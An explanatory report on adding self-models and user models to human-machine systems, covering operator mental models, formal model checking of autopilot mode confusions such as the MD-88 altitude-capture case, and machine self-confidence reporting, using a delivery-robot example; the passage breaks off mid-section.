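# Adding models of the machine's reasoning and of the operator's mental model to human-machine systems: design, cost and understanding

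## What the two kinds of model are and where they sit in the loop

In a human-machine loop, a person and an automated system repeatedly observe and act on each other's output while doing a task. Examples include a pilot using an autopilot and a programmer checking an AI agent's code. The person, or operator, predicts what the machine will do from a mental model, which is their own understanding of how it works. Designers can leave this understanding to training and experience, or they can add models to the machine. A self-model represents the machine's own reasoning, competence or limits. A user model represents what a person knows, believes, wants or is likely to do.

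Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, describe the person and the machine as coupled control loops. Each compares the current state of the task with a target, acts to narrow the gap, and checks again. Prediction matters in this model because each side's output is part of the other's input. Schrills and Franke present it as a conceptual framework that still needs testing.

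### What each side has to predict

Suppose a robot delivers parcels along pavements while an operator in an office watches its camera feed and a map. She can stop the robot, reroute it or drive it by hand. Roadworks are blocking the pavement on its route. The operator needs to predict whether the cameras will pick out the barrier, whether the robot will wait or go round, and whether it will ask for help before it gets stuck. The robot's software needs to estimate how soon she will answer a request, and whether she knows about the roadworks or will mistake a detour for a fault and override it.

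In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) list mutual predictability as one of four basic requirements for joint activity. People often predict a human teammate by asking what they themselves would be thinking, but according to the same article, this usually fails with machines. Operators therefore need another way to predict what a machine will do. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) ask designers to ensure from the start that operators can see what the automation is doing and will do next, and can redirect it.

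Airline pilots sometimes don't understand what the cockpit automation is doing. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on surveys, incident reports, simulator studies and conversations with pilots, and found that the same questions kept coming up, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

### Acting, reasoning, and reasoning about reasoning

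A self-model needs a place in the machine's decision process. *Metareasoning* (Cox and Raja, 2008), a short manifesto for artificial intelligence researchers, divides that process into three levels. The ground level is doing, such as a robot rolling along the pavement and braking. The object level is reasoning, where a planner takes in sensor data and selects the next action. The meta-level is reasoning about that reasoning, or metareasoning.

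The meta-level receives information from the planner about how the planning is going (monitoring) and decides how much planning to do and what kind (control). This parallels the ordinary cycle one level below, in which the planner receives information about the world through perception and selects actions to take in it.

The most basic control decision is whether to act or keep thinking. It arises with an anytime algorithm, a planner that always has a best plan so far and keeps refining it. The meta-level should let the planner run only while the expected benefit of more planning outweighs the delay. Suppose the robot at the barrier has found a detour of 14 minutes, and past runs suggest that five more seconds of planning will shorten it by twenty seconds on average. The robot should keep planning. If the five seconds after that are expected to save only two seconds, it should then set off.

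Monitoring can be as simple as keeping a table of statistics. Cox and Raja cite Zilberstein, who kept profiles of how well past metareasoning choices had performed and used them to guide later ones. The twenty-second estimate would come from a profile like that. Monitoring can also record the reasoning itself. Meta-AQUA, a program that Cox built with Ram to explain odd events in stories, kept a trace of the decisions that led to each explanation. When an explanation failed, a learning component searched the trace for the reason and set goals for what to learn next. An engineer could learn from a profile that the robot's planner tends to do badly in rain, but would need the trace to find out which step went wrong this morning.

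The self-model is a lasting record, built up through monitoring, of what the machine does well and badly. In Cox and Raja's account, it helps to select a reasoning strategy that suits the task. If the record shows that the robot's obstacle detector misses mesh fencing at dusk, the robot can slow down near roadworks in the evening or call the operator. However, meta-level control can interfere with performance on the ground. For example, a robot may be left standing in the road while it works out how to plan.

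In *Metareasoning*, their introduction to a later book, Cox and Raja acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition of the term and that authors use different words for the same concept. The focus of research has shifted since 2008, when Cox and Raja thought monitoring had been studied less than control. In *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, Shakarian (2026) finds the largest advances in detecting errors and very little work on controlling how a machine uses its resources.

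The operator appears nowhere in the three-level scheme. She sees what the robot does at the ground level, such as stopping and turning, but the rest stays hidden unless a designer shows the monitoring on her screen. Schrills and Franke expect the hidden part to grow because AI systems nest loops inside loops. One of their examples is a writing assistant that runs an online search and has to decide when it has searched enough. A user model usually sits at a lower level than a self-model, because the planner uses it much as it uses the map. The meta-level can use it too, for instance when the robot has to choose between planning for another minute and asking an operator who may be busy.

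### Four models that are easy to confuse

*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a US National Research Council report, attributes the confusion over the term "mental model" to writers who do not make clear who holds the model or what it represents. The delivery example involves at least four models, only one of which is in a person's head.

| Model | Where it is | What it represents | In the delivery example |
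|---|---|---|---|
| World model | In the machine | The task and the surroundings | Streets, barriers, kerb heights, travel times |
| Self-model | In the machine | The machine's own reasoning, competence or limits | The detector misses mesh fencing at dusk |
| User model | In the machine | What the operator knows, believes, wants or is likely to do | She answers within a minute and has not heard about the roadworks |
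| Mental model | In the operator's head | How the machine works | It drives round anything it cannot cross |

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) uses $M^R$ for the robot's own planning model and $M^R_h$ for the human's model of the robot. The robot has no access to $M^R_h$ and must work with an approximation, $\tilde{M}^R_h$. This is the estimated mental model, the part of the user model that covers what the operator believes about the machine and its task. Another part of the user model, $\tilde{M}^H_r$, approximates the operator's own goals and capabilities, so that the robot can help her or at least keep out of her way.

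A planning model here has five components: facts that may be true or false, actions, a starting state, a goal, and a cost for each action. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Two models written this way can differ in a single line. For example, the action "cross the kerb" might require a kerb lower than ten centimetres in $M^R$, while the operator's mental model lacks that condition. When the kerb is too high, the robot takes a detour because that is the lowest-cost plan that works in its model. The operator expects it to go straight over, which it cannot do, so the detour looks to her like a malfunction. If $\tilde{M}^R_h$ records that she is missing the condition, the robot can tell her about it, which is the idea behind model reconciliation.

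$M^R$ fits in two rows of the table because it describes both the surroundings and what the robot can do in them. It doesn't include how often the planner or the cameras are wrong, but a self-model adds that information.

Designers cannot directly access an operator's mental model. Norman, in a chapter of *Mental Models* (1983), observed that people keep revising such models as they use a system, and that the models have to be functional but are usually not technically accurate. He called a scientist's account of one "a model of a model". Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, call it notoriously difficult and expensive to extract a mental model from an individual. People learn and forget, and during a task they use only the knowledge that seems relevant. In Sreedharan and colleagues' formalism, a model with *k* uncertain components represents 2^*k* possible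 models, so ten uncertain components in a model of the operator's beliefs leave 1,024 candidates.

### Before deployment and during operation

Designers can use a model of the operator during design without building it into the machine. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, described an autopilot and a pilot's plausible mental model as two state machines, and had a program search their possible joint behaviour for a point where they disagree. He needed only the expectations that training materials would naturally produce, not the beliefs of any particular pilot. The autopilot itself did not contain the mental model. Designers also write what the National Research Council report calls prescriptive models, which are accounts of what the user *should* know. Researchers write descriptive models, which try to capture what the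 user does know.

A run-time model stays in the machine and influences its next action. Adding a run-time model of the user is a large change. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that reasoning with the human's mental model affects almost every part of an agent's architecture, from its estimate of the current state to its choice of action.

The same content can serve at design time or run time. A test report that lists the kerbs the robot failed to climb is a design-time model of its competence. If engineers load that list into the robot and have the planner check it before every route, it becomes a run-time self-model. The report takes no computing power on the street, but it will be out of date once a wheel wears down. So will the list in the robot, unless engineers also build monitoring to update it.

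### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

An explicit model is one that a person can inspect and correct, such as the kerb list or a written set of preconditions. An implicit model comes from training and is spread over a network's parameters, so it has no single line for an engineer to correct.

Shakarian describes a Sudoku system with an implicit check on its own work. One neural network fills in the grid, another trained to find errors picks out the entries that look wrong, and a conventional symbolic solver repairs them. The error-finding network does part of the job of a self-model, but without producing reasons, and Shakarian likens it to a person's intuition that an answer is right or wrong. Other systems, such as EDCIM, learn their error checks as readable rules. EDCIM turns mathematical word problems into equations and uses its rules to prompt a more powerful language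 model to make corrections.

User models divide in the same way. Sreedharan and colleagues consider cases where the robot has a written model of the human's expectations, and cases where it learns a substitute from people's feedback on its behaviour. If the written version wrongly assumes that the operator knows about the kerb limit, an engineer can change that entry. To fix the same mistake in the learned version, the engineer has to collect more feedback and retrain it. Mistakes are easier to find in the written version, though it is no more likely to be right.

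### Surprise, mode confusion and appropriate reliance

An automation surprise occurs when a machine behaves differently from what its operator expected. Woods and Sarter found that the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's mental model has gaps, and feedback about present and future behaviour is weak. The delivery robot meets all three conditions when it turns off its route without being told to, while the person watching has never heard of the kerb limit and sees only a moving dot on the screen.

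Mode confusion is an automation surprise caused by the machine being in a different mode from the one the operator assumes. Rushby's worked example is an autopilot that climbed through its assigned altitude in a simulator. Bredereke and Lankenau recount a fatal case, the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, roughly 1,000 feet a minute, but the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode and took the aircraft down at 3,300 feet a minute. The crash happened at night in poor weather and killed 87 people.

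The mismatch usually begins before anyone notices it. Suppose the robot has a *yield* mode, in which it waits for pedestrians and then moves off, and a *hold* mode, in which it waits until the operator releases it. While the robot is waiting, the two modes look identical from the office. If it slips from yield to hold, the operator's mental model is wrong from that moment, but she sees no sign of this until the pavement clears and the robot stays put. Bredereke and Lankenau give a small formal example of the same problem, in which the machine and the mental model diverge at the second input but their outputs don't differ until the fourth. Woods and Sarter report that cockpit crews generally discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour and seldom from the displays, which may leave too little time to recover.

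Surprise concerns prediction, while appropriate reliance means that the operator uses the machine where it is good enough for the task and not elsewhere. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) name two ways to fail at this. Misuse is relying on automation where its assumptions do not hold, and disuse is rejecting capabilities that it has. They add that reliance is often a matter of degree, since an operator can hand over some functions and keep others.

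Where the machine gives advice, researchers apply a stricter test that judges each decision separately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review studies in which the person should accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) uses the same definition. An operator can get good results and still fail this test. If 95 of the robot's 100 proposed routes are sound and she approves every one, she is right 95 times and over-relies five times, without having distinguished good routes from bad. A questionnaire about trust is not enough to show whether she relies on the machine appropriately, because she may trust a machine that she uses badly, or distrust one that her job requires her to use. Raees and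 Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, with no consensus on the metric.

### One more thing to understand

A robot could use a self-model to warn its operator that its cameras are unreliable at dusk, and a user model to recognize that she has not heard about the roadworks. Either model might prevent a surprise, but each also changes what the robot does, so she has to account for it when predicting the robot's behavior.

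Klein and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that making agents more adaptable may also make them less predictable, and that operators may hesitate to adapt to a system that keeps adapting to them. Suppose the robot's user model records that the operator ignores routine messages, and the robot stops sending them. Silence, which used to mean that the robot had nothing to report, may now also mean that the software expected her to ignore the report. She cannot tell which unless she knows about the user model.

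Self-models raise the same problem, because a signal that is useful inside the machine may be poor information for a person. Shakarian cites EDCIM, whose error alarms had a precision of 0.488, so slightly more than half were false, although the system's overall accuracy was 0.877. A false alarm handled within the software uses some extra computation, but one shown to the operator takes her attention, and after a morning of them she would have good reason to ignore the next. Anyone considering adding a model therefore has to ask whether it will remove more misunderstanding about the machine than it creates.

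## Checking the design against the operator's mental model before adding anything

Before adding a model to a machine, a designer can check whether the machine itself is the problem. Operators may mispredict it because a mode changes in a way they wouldn't expect, or because the display leaves out a fact they need. Changing the mode or the display can prevent the surprise without adding a model to run, maintain or explain.

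Much of the evidence for checking the design first comes from cockpits. For NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) collected their work on pilots' experience with the flight management system (the computer that flies a programmed route), an experiment on how well pilots understood it, and a paper on mode errors. Pilots told them they were surprised by mode changes they had not commanded, which happened when the aircraft reached a target or when the automation intervened to protect the aircraft. Training had taught the pilots enough to make the system work, especially in standard situations.

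### Running two state machines side by side

A state machine is a list of the states something can be in, with rules for how each event moves it from one state to another. Rushby used a program called a model checker to compare a state machine of an autopilot with one of a pilot's mental model. The program applies events to both state machines in every possible order and tests whether they still match. When they don't, it prints the sequence of events that led to the mismatch, which gives the designer a specific case to fix.

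Test pilots in a simulator behave more like real pilots than a state machine does, but they can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby accepts a much cruder model of the pilot so that he can cover all the sequences. He points to hardware and protocol design, where exhaustive search of a simplified model generally finds more problems than partial testing of the real system. He recommends the method as an addition to experiments with people. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review a wider family of such techniques in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. Like Rushby, they justify the techniques on the grounds that failures often come from combinations of conditions and actions that are hard to anticipate.

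The models can leave out most of the physics. Rushby's rules even allow an aircraft to arrive at an altitude before getting near it. A design that never disagrees with the mental model under these loose rules won't disagree under stricter ones either, since stricter rules only remove possible sequences of events. Loose rules can produce false alarms, and the analyst adds detail when one turns up.

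### An autopilot that climbed past its altitude

Rushby's main example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had abandoned an approach and levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the control panel, which armed a setting called altitude capture. While capture is armed, the aircraft climbs only as far as the selected altitude.

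A separate setting, the pitch mode, controls how the aircraft climbs. In vertical-speed mode it climbs at a fixed rate, and in airspeed mode it climbs at whatever rate keeps the chosen airspeed. When the aircraft gets close to the selected altitude, the autopilot switches without a command to a levelling-off mode, shown to pilots as ALT CAP. It then disarms capture, because the levelling-off mode now performs that function.

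The captain began the climb at about 2,000 feet a minute in vertical-speed mode and switched to airspeed mode at 4,000 feet. Three seconds later the autopilot started to level off and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second after that, he turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute, which put the autopilot back into vertical-speed mode with no limit on the climb. As the aircraft passed its assigned altitude he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled at about 5,500 feet.

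Rushby models the autopilot with only two variables. $P$ is the pitch mode (vertical speed, airspeed, levelling off or altitude hold), and $A$ records whether capture is armed. A third variable, $B$, represents the pilot's mental model and is true when the pilot believes the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. In this mental model, pressing the capture button switches the altitude limit on or off, reaching the altitude switches it off, and nothing else affects it. The mental model doesn't include the levelling-off mode.

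That omission is not yet a fault, since a good mental model leaves out details that the pilot can safely ignore. The question is whether ignoring this one ever leads to a wrong prediction. Rushby therefore states an invariant, a condition that has to hold in every reachable state:

$$B = (A \lor P = \text{levelling off})$$

The invariant is that the pilot should expect the aircraft to stop at the target altitude exactly when capture is armed or the autopilot is already levelling off. The events are the three pitch-mode selections, pressing the capture button, nearing that altitude and reaching it. The model checker took 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer to find a sequence of events that breaks the invariant.

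| Event | Pitch mode ($P$) | Capture armed ($A$) | Pilot expects a stop ($B$) | Invariant holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

This is the simulator incident without the inessential steps. The pilot's last action looks harmless because a few seconds earlier it would only have changed the rate of climb.

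### The repair that caused another surprise

Leveson and Palmer had already found this fault by searching a formal description of the autopilot by hand for mode changes that happen without a command. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches altitude hold. The levelling-off mode would then be only a way of flying the last part of the climb, and if the pilot selected vertical speed during it, the climb would still have an altitude limit.

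When Rushby put this repair into his model, the checker found a new disagreement after two events. The pilot arms capture and then selects altitude hold to pause the climb. The repaired autopilot disarms capture whenever it enters altitude hold, so the limit is gone, but the pilot still expects it to apply when the climb resumes. The original design didn't have this problem. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals and that the autopilot might start switching back and forth between modes, but they did not report this sequence in their manual review.

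At this point Rushby could have changed either the autopilot or the mental model. He chose to let altitude hold suspend capture without disarming it. The checker then produced a third disagreement. The pilot arms capture, the aircraft begins to level off, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. This disarms capture, as the pilot expects, but the aircraft keeps levelling off because the pitch mode hasn't changed.

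His last change disables the capture button during levelling off, and the checker then finds no error. The search covers 7 states and applies 41 rules in 0.23 seconds. The rule count is easy to verify by hand, since six kinds of event in each of seven states make 42 combinations and disabling the button removes one.

Disabling the button also changes the mental model, because Rushby applies the same restriction to $B$. A pilot has to know that pressing the button does nothing while the aircraft is levelling off. A designer who adopted this version would have to teach that rule or show it on the panel.

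Rushby says he has no idea whether his model matches the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot, so the results are evidence about the method, not those aircraft. The method found a known fault, a fault in a published repair and another problem with the button, and no run took more than a quarter of a second. Larger designs have many more states, though Rushby notes that model checkers routinely handle tens of millions.

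### A forgetful pilot and an indicator light

So far the pilot has a perfect memory. Rushby relaxes this by adding an event that can flip $B$ at any moment, so a pilot who armed capture may come to believe she didn't. With only this change, the checker reports many errors.

He then adds a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and a rule that the pilot looks at it before every action and corrects her belief to match. He also relaxes the test so that the pilot's belief has to be right only after she acts, since that is when she needs to predict the consequences. Under these conditions, the checker finds no errors in the repaired design. Her belief can still be wrong while the aircraft approaches its altitude, but she will correct it before she next touches the controls.

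The result depends heavily on the pilot looking at the light every time. The MD-88 already had a similar indication, a window that went from "ALT" to blank when the autopilot disarmed capture. If the captain had read it before turning the wheel, he would have known that no limit was armed any more. He turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the change, too soon for anyone to have read and acted on it. A model checker can establish that a display contains enough information for a pilot who always reads it, but not that pilots will have time to read it.

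### When no mental model can work

Some machines are unpredictable even to an operator with perfect memory and attention. Rushby (2001) studies such an autopilot in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, using descriptions published by Degani and Heymann. Suppose the pilot selects a climb to 27,000 feet, and the autopilot switches to capture mode at 25,000 feet to begin levelling off. At 26,000 feet, the pilot turns the altitude dial to a new value.

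| New value on the dial | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| 27,500 feet | Climbs to 27,500 and levels off |
| 26,500 feet | Climbs to 26,500 and levels off |
| 25,500 feet | Descends to 25,500 and levels off |
| 24,500 feet | Climbs without limit |

The autopilot stores the altitude at which it entered capture mode, here 25,000 feet, and accepts a new target only if it is above that altitude. Otherwise the aircraft keeps climbing. From the first three rows, a pilot might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the aircraft always goes to the altitude on the dial.

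The last case happened to an airline crew in 1989. They were climbing to 27,000 feet and had just passed 26,500 when air traffic control told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer set 24,000 on the dial after the autopilot had entered capture mode, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet.

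The training manual suggests another mental model, in which turning the dial during capture returns the autopilot to vertical-speed mode, with an altitude limit only if the new altitude is still ahead of the aircraft. This model predicts the autopilot's behavior correctly for 24,500 feet but not for 25,500. Rushby shows that no compromise between the two models can work either, because the outcome depends on the stored altitude, which the panel doesn't show. A pilot could in theory watch for the mode change and note the altimeter reading, but Rushby considers this inconsistent with the work of flying.

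Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, turn this kind of argument into a general test. They use a logic in which a person knows a fact only if it is true in every situation that would look the same to her. Writing $s \sim_h s'$ when the human $h$ has exactly the same information in situations $s$ and $s'$, the definition is:

$$K_h\varphi \text{ holds in } s \iff \varphi \text{ is true in every } s' \text{ with } s \sim_h s'$$

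This definition describes an ideal reasoner who draws every possible conclusion from what she sees. Moses and Shamo add a more realistic operator, who reads the display, notices some things automatically (such as which of two numbers is larger), and then applies the rules in her mental model once, without building long chains of inference. Her knowledge is *sound* if everything she concludes is true, and *adequate* if she also recognises every unacceptable state of the system.

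An operator with sound knowledge provably can't know anything that the ideal reasoner doesn't. If the ideal reasoner can't tell a dangerous state from a safe one, training can't help an operator do so, and the designer has to change the machine or the display.

Moses and Shamo use the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator entered the treatment data and then corrected it so quickly that the machine did not register the correction. The screen showed the new values, but the machine gave the dose for the old ones. Everything the operator could see was the same as in a normal treatment, so she could not have had adequate knowledge. Moses and Shamo show that adequate knowledge would be possible if the machine indicated whether it had processed the edited values. They don't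 recommend adding a display element for every fact an operator might need.

For the autopilot, Rushby suggests a light beside the altitude window that comes on when the aircraft is going to level off. A more radical option is to change the machine so that turning the dial during capture always sends the aircraft to the new altitude. The 1989 crew had proposed blocking any climb above the last assigned altitude after a pilot selects a lower one. Rushby thinks this would have prevented their incident but would not have given pilots a simple and accurate mental model.

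### Finding out how much the display has to show

Degani and Heymann say an interface should be *correct*, so that the operator can always predict what matters for her task, and *succinct*, with no more states and distinctions than those predictions require. An interface that exactly copied the machine's internal workings would be correct, but few operators could use it.

The correctness check combines the machine with the operator's model of it and searches for three kinds of bad state, which Bredereke and Lankenau list as error, blocking and augmenting states. In an error state, the operator's model has the machine in one mode when it is in another. In a blocking state, the machine can make a change missing from the operator's model. In an augmenting state, the operator's model includes a change that the machine won't make.

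Bredereke and Lankenau give their own formal definition of agreement, which treats the mental model as a specification that the machine has to satisfy. A *trace* is a sequence of events, and a *failure* is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse afterwards. For a machine $M$ and a mental model $U$, they require:

$$\text{traces}(M) \subseteq \text{traces}(U) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{failures}(M) \subseteq \text{failures}(U)$$

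The machine must do everything the operator's mental model requires and nothing it rules out. The mental model can allow several outcomes when the operator knows that she can't predict which one will occur. For example, if someone dials a number and expects either a ringing tone or an engaged tone, the telephone can produce either one without surprising them, but the telephone itself must not start ringing.

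Degani and Heymann also derive an interface from a machine model and a task. The designer first specifies which states the operator has to tell apart for the task. The procedure then checks whether the display could show each pair of states as one. It rejects a pair if the operator has to tell the two states apart, or if some event would lead from them to an already rejected pair. It repeats this until there are no more pairs to reject, then groups the states into as few displayed states as possible without combining a rejected pair. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, the method also generates the corresponding information for the user manual.

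The MD-88 rule set is small enough to try this on. If the pilot's task is to predict whether the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude, there are four situations to consider in Rushby's model of the original autopilot, including one in which the pilot arms capture again during levelling off.

| Situation | Will it stop? | After selecting vertical speed | After pressing the capture button |
|---|---|---|---|
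| Off | No | Off | Armed |
| Armed | Yes | Armed | Off |
| Levelling off | Yes | Off | Levelling off, re-armed |
| Levelling off, re-armed | Yes | Armed | Levelling off |

The four states form six pairs. The display can't combine "off" with any of the other three states, because only "off" has no limit. Selecting vertical speed removes the limit from "levelling off" but not from "armed" or "levelling off, re-armed", which rules out two more pairs. The last pair is "armed" and "levelling off, re-armed". Pressing the capture button removes the limit in one and leaves the aircraft levelling off in the other, so the display can't combine these either, and the pilot has to keep track of all four states.

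The MD-88 showed the pitch mode and whether capture was armed, which is enough to distinguish the four situations. Its interface was correct for this task but could have been simpler if the autopilot had been simpler. The autopilot in the 1989 incident, by contrast, left out a fact that the pilots needed.

### Measuring how hard a machine is to understand

Rushby proposes using the same procedure to get a rough measure of a machine's complexity, by looking for the simplest mental model that can accurately track the machine. If that model needs many states, or something like a stack (a memory of earlier modes that the operator has to unwind in order), the machine may be too complex for people to operate reliably. Designers could use the measure to compare two versions of a machine, or to see how much a new display helps. Rushby gives no data on whether the measure predicts pilots' errors.

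By this measure the original MD-88 model scores four. Rushby's final version scores three, because the re-armed situation no longer exists. "Armed" and "levelling off" must stay separate, since the capture button works in one and not in the other. If pressing the button during levelling off cancelled the capture and returned the autopilot to vertical-speed mode, these two could merge. The score would drop to two, and the pilot would need only the belief that Rushby started with, that there is either a limit or no limit. Engineers might have good reasons not to build the button this way, but the measure shows them that the pilot must then distinguish three situations instead of two.

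Mental models also change with experience. Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, takes up two processes described by the researcher Denis Javaux. Operators forget transitions that they rarely meet, and they merge rules that resemble each other. Rushby suggests building both into the design process:

1. Write a mental model based on the manual and check it against the machine.
2. Change the design until they agree.
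3. Simplify the mental model by dropping the rare transitions and merging the similar rules.
4. Check the machine again, and redesign it if the simplified model now fails.

Rushby's repaired autopilot might fail the last step. Pilots would seldom press the capture button while levelling off, so they would be likely to forget the rule that it does nothing at that point. A pilot who forgot the rule and pressed the button would believe she had cancelled the capture, but the aircraft would level off anyway. The version with a cancelling button would pass, because it has no special rule to forget.

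A designer can also use an old machine as the mental model for a new one. Rushby gives the example of a pilot moving from an Airbus A320 to an A340. Any difference between how the two aircraft behave shows what the conversion training should cover. The delivery company could do the same before updating its robots' software. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, interface changes can also introduce new errors and clash with what people have already learned.

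### The objection that nobody can read a mental model

Rushby agrees that an individual operator's mental model is difficult to extract, but argues that the method doesn't need one. In his view, most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately", rather than from an individual pilot's odd beliefs, and a generic model is enough to expose such a design. Bredereke and Lankenau add that a confusion found with an imperfect model could still happen to other people.

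The 1989 case supports this reply well, because its proof covers every mental model a pilot could build from the panel. The MD-88 case supports it less strongly, because a pilot who knew all four situations and checked the display could have predicted the autopilot's behaviour. The finding therefore depends on Rushby's judgement that pilots will think in terms of a simple limit, and the captain's remark suggests that at least one did.

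Rushby and his colleagues have applied the method to the autopilots of the MD-88, the A320 and the Boeing 737. Rushby reports that in each case a plausible mental model led to exactly the scenarios behind known surprises. This is weaker evidence than predicting a new fault, because the analysts already knew what had gone wrong. The problems the checker found in Leveson and Palmer's repair are closer to such a prediction, although they were found only in analysis.

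People also may not think about automation in terms of states. Rushby mentions some experimental support for the view that operators instead remember chains of actions for achieving particular goals. He suggests that the answer may depend on how well someone understands the system. If operators do think in chains of actions, a state machine could miss some of their mistakes. The faults it finds in the display would still matter, because operators need the missing information however they think.

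A designer therefore learns much less when the checker finds no fault than when it reports one. Rushby describes the work as looking for bugs, not proving that there are none. A clean result shows only that one particular mental model never disagrees with one particular description of the machine.

### What the state machines leave out

The early models do not include the aircraft. Bass, Feigh and colleagues (2011), in *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems*, accept this as a valid objection because the aircraft's movement is what surprises pilots. Modeling that movement requires continuous quantities such as speed and altitude, and exact methods can seldom handle more than five of them. Bass and colleagues instead use rough relations, such as "if the nose is up, the aircraft will be higher later than it is now."

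They test this on a protection built into older Airbus aircraft. If the aircraft exceeded its maximum safe speed during a descent, the autopilot switched to a mode that gave priority to airspeed. During an approach, crews usually set the target altitude above the aircraft in case they had to abandon the landing. In the new mode, the aircraft then climbed towards that altitude at maximum thrust, just as the pilots were preparing to land. In September 1994 a similar protection contributed to an incident in which a Tarom Airbus A310 approaching Paris pitched up violently and stalled. Airbus later changed the automation itself, as in the MD-88 repair. The autopilot now stays in the descent mode and adjusts the angle of flight to keep the speed within limits.

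Rough relations can produce scenarios that no real aircraft could fly. Bass and colleagues therefore add constraints until a scenario looks realistic or disappears, and plan to reproduce the remaining scenarios in a detailed simulator. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the two techniques so that designers can find surprises early. The model checker searches widely, and the simulation shows how a scenario would unfold over time.

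The method barely covers attention and memory. Rushby's model lets a forgetful pilot lose one belief, but it doesn't represent how hard it is to recall the right mental model under pressure or how many other things demand her attention. Bredereke and Lankenau also report Hourizi and Johnson's criticism that mode errors don't fully explain surprises. People may lack knowledge about the task, and they tend to notice evidence that confirms the mode they already believe in, so even a correct display may not help them.

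Learned components are harder to check this way. The delivery robot's yield and hold modes fit easily into a state machine, but the neural network that detects obstacles does not. Its output depends on the whole camera image, so the operator could not predict from a short list of states which barriers it will miss. The same is true of an AI agent built on a language model, whose next action can depend on everything in the conversation so far.

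Designers can still check the ordinary software around a learned component. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission before running each command, and the operator selects "don't ask again". She assumes the permission ends with the current task, but the software keeps it until she closes the program. A model checker would find this mismatch in a sequence of only three events: she grants the permission, starts a new task, and the agent runs the command without asking. Ending the permission with the task, or displaying it while it is active, would fix the problem. Neither change would help her predict which command the language model will generate, or whether it will be the right one.

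## Giving the machine a model of its own competence

A self-model built from test runs can record how often the robot's obstacle detector misses barriers and in what conditions, whereas a model checker can't show the delivery company which barriers the detector will miss. The robot could use this self-model to tell the operator how well a route is likely to go and to choose how much to do without her. For example, it could cross quiet roads alone and ask before crossing busy ones.

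A report may be wrong, though, and a robot that chooses when to ask follows a rule that she has to learn.

### Five places to look for trouble

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework for producing such reports. It is designed mainly for machines that plan with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. A program called a solver turns the model into a policy, which gives an action for every state. The framework scores five factors that affect whether the policy will work.

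| Factor | What it scores | A problem in the delivery example |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | Whether the machine's goals match what the person wanted | She wanted the parcel kept dry, but the rewards count only minutes |
| Model validity | Whether events match the model's predictions | The model assumes full speed on a pavement where the wheels slip |
| Solver quality | How the policy compares with one from a trusted solver | The robot planned for two seconds and missed a shorter route |
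| Expected outcome | How the likely results compare with a standard that a person sets | Most simulated deliveries arrive late |
| Past experience | How earlier attempts at similar tasks went | Another robot got stuck in the same street last week |

Separate scores help the operator locate a problem. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' simulations, a delivery truck's solver had not finished working out its policy. Every run fell short of the required reward, so the expected-outcome score was −1, the lowest possible. The forecast was accurate, but an operator who saw only that score might conclude that the route was impossible, when the remedy was to let the solver finish. The operator therefore needs to see the solver score as well, though both scores can mislead if the model is wrong.

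Finding the best possible policy for a large map usually takes too long, so Israelsen and colleagues score a solver by comparing it with a slow, trusted one. They run the trusted solver on many maps in advance and train a second model to predict the rewards that solver would earn on a new map. The machine compares that prediction with simulated rewards from its own quicker policy. Israelsen and colleagues give working methods for scoring solver quality and expected outcome, but only outline how to score user intent and past experience.

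### From 100 simulated runs to one sentence

Operators in experiments have seen the expected-outcome score most often. Before starting a task, the machine simulates its policy many times and records the total reward from each run. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, used 100 runs for a robot crossing a grid. The robot earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for driving into a crater and one for each move.

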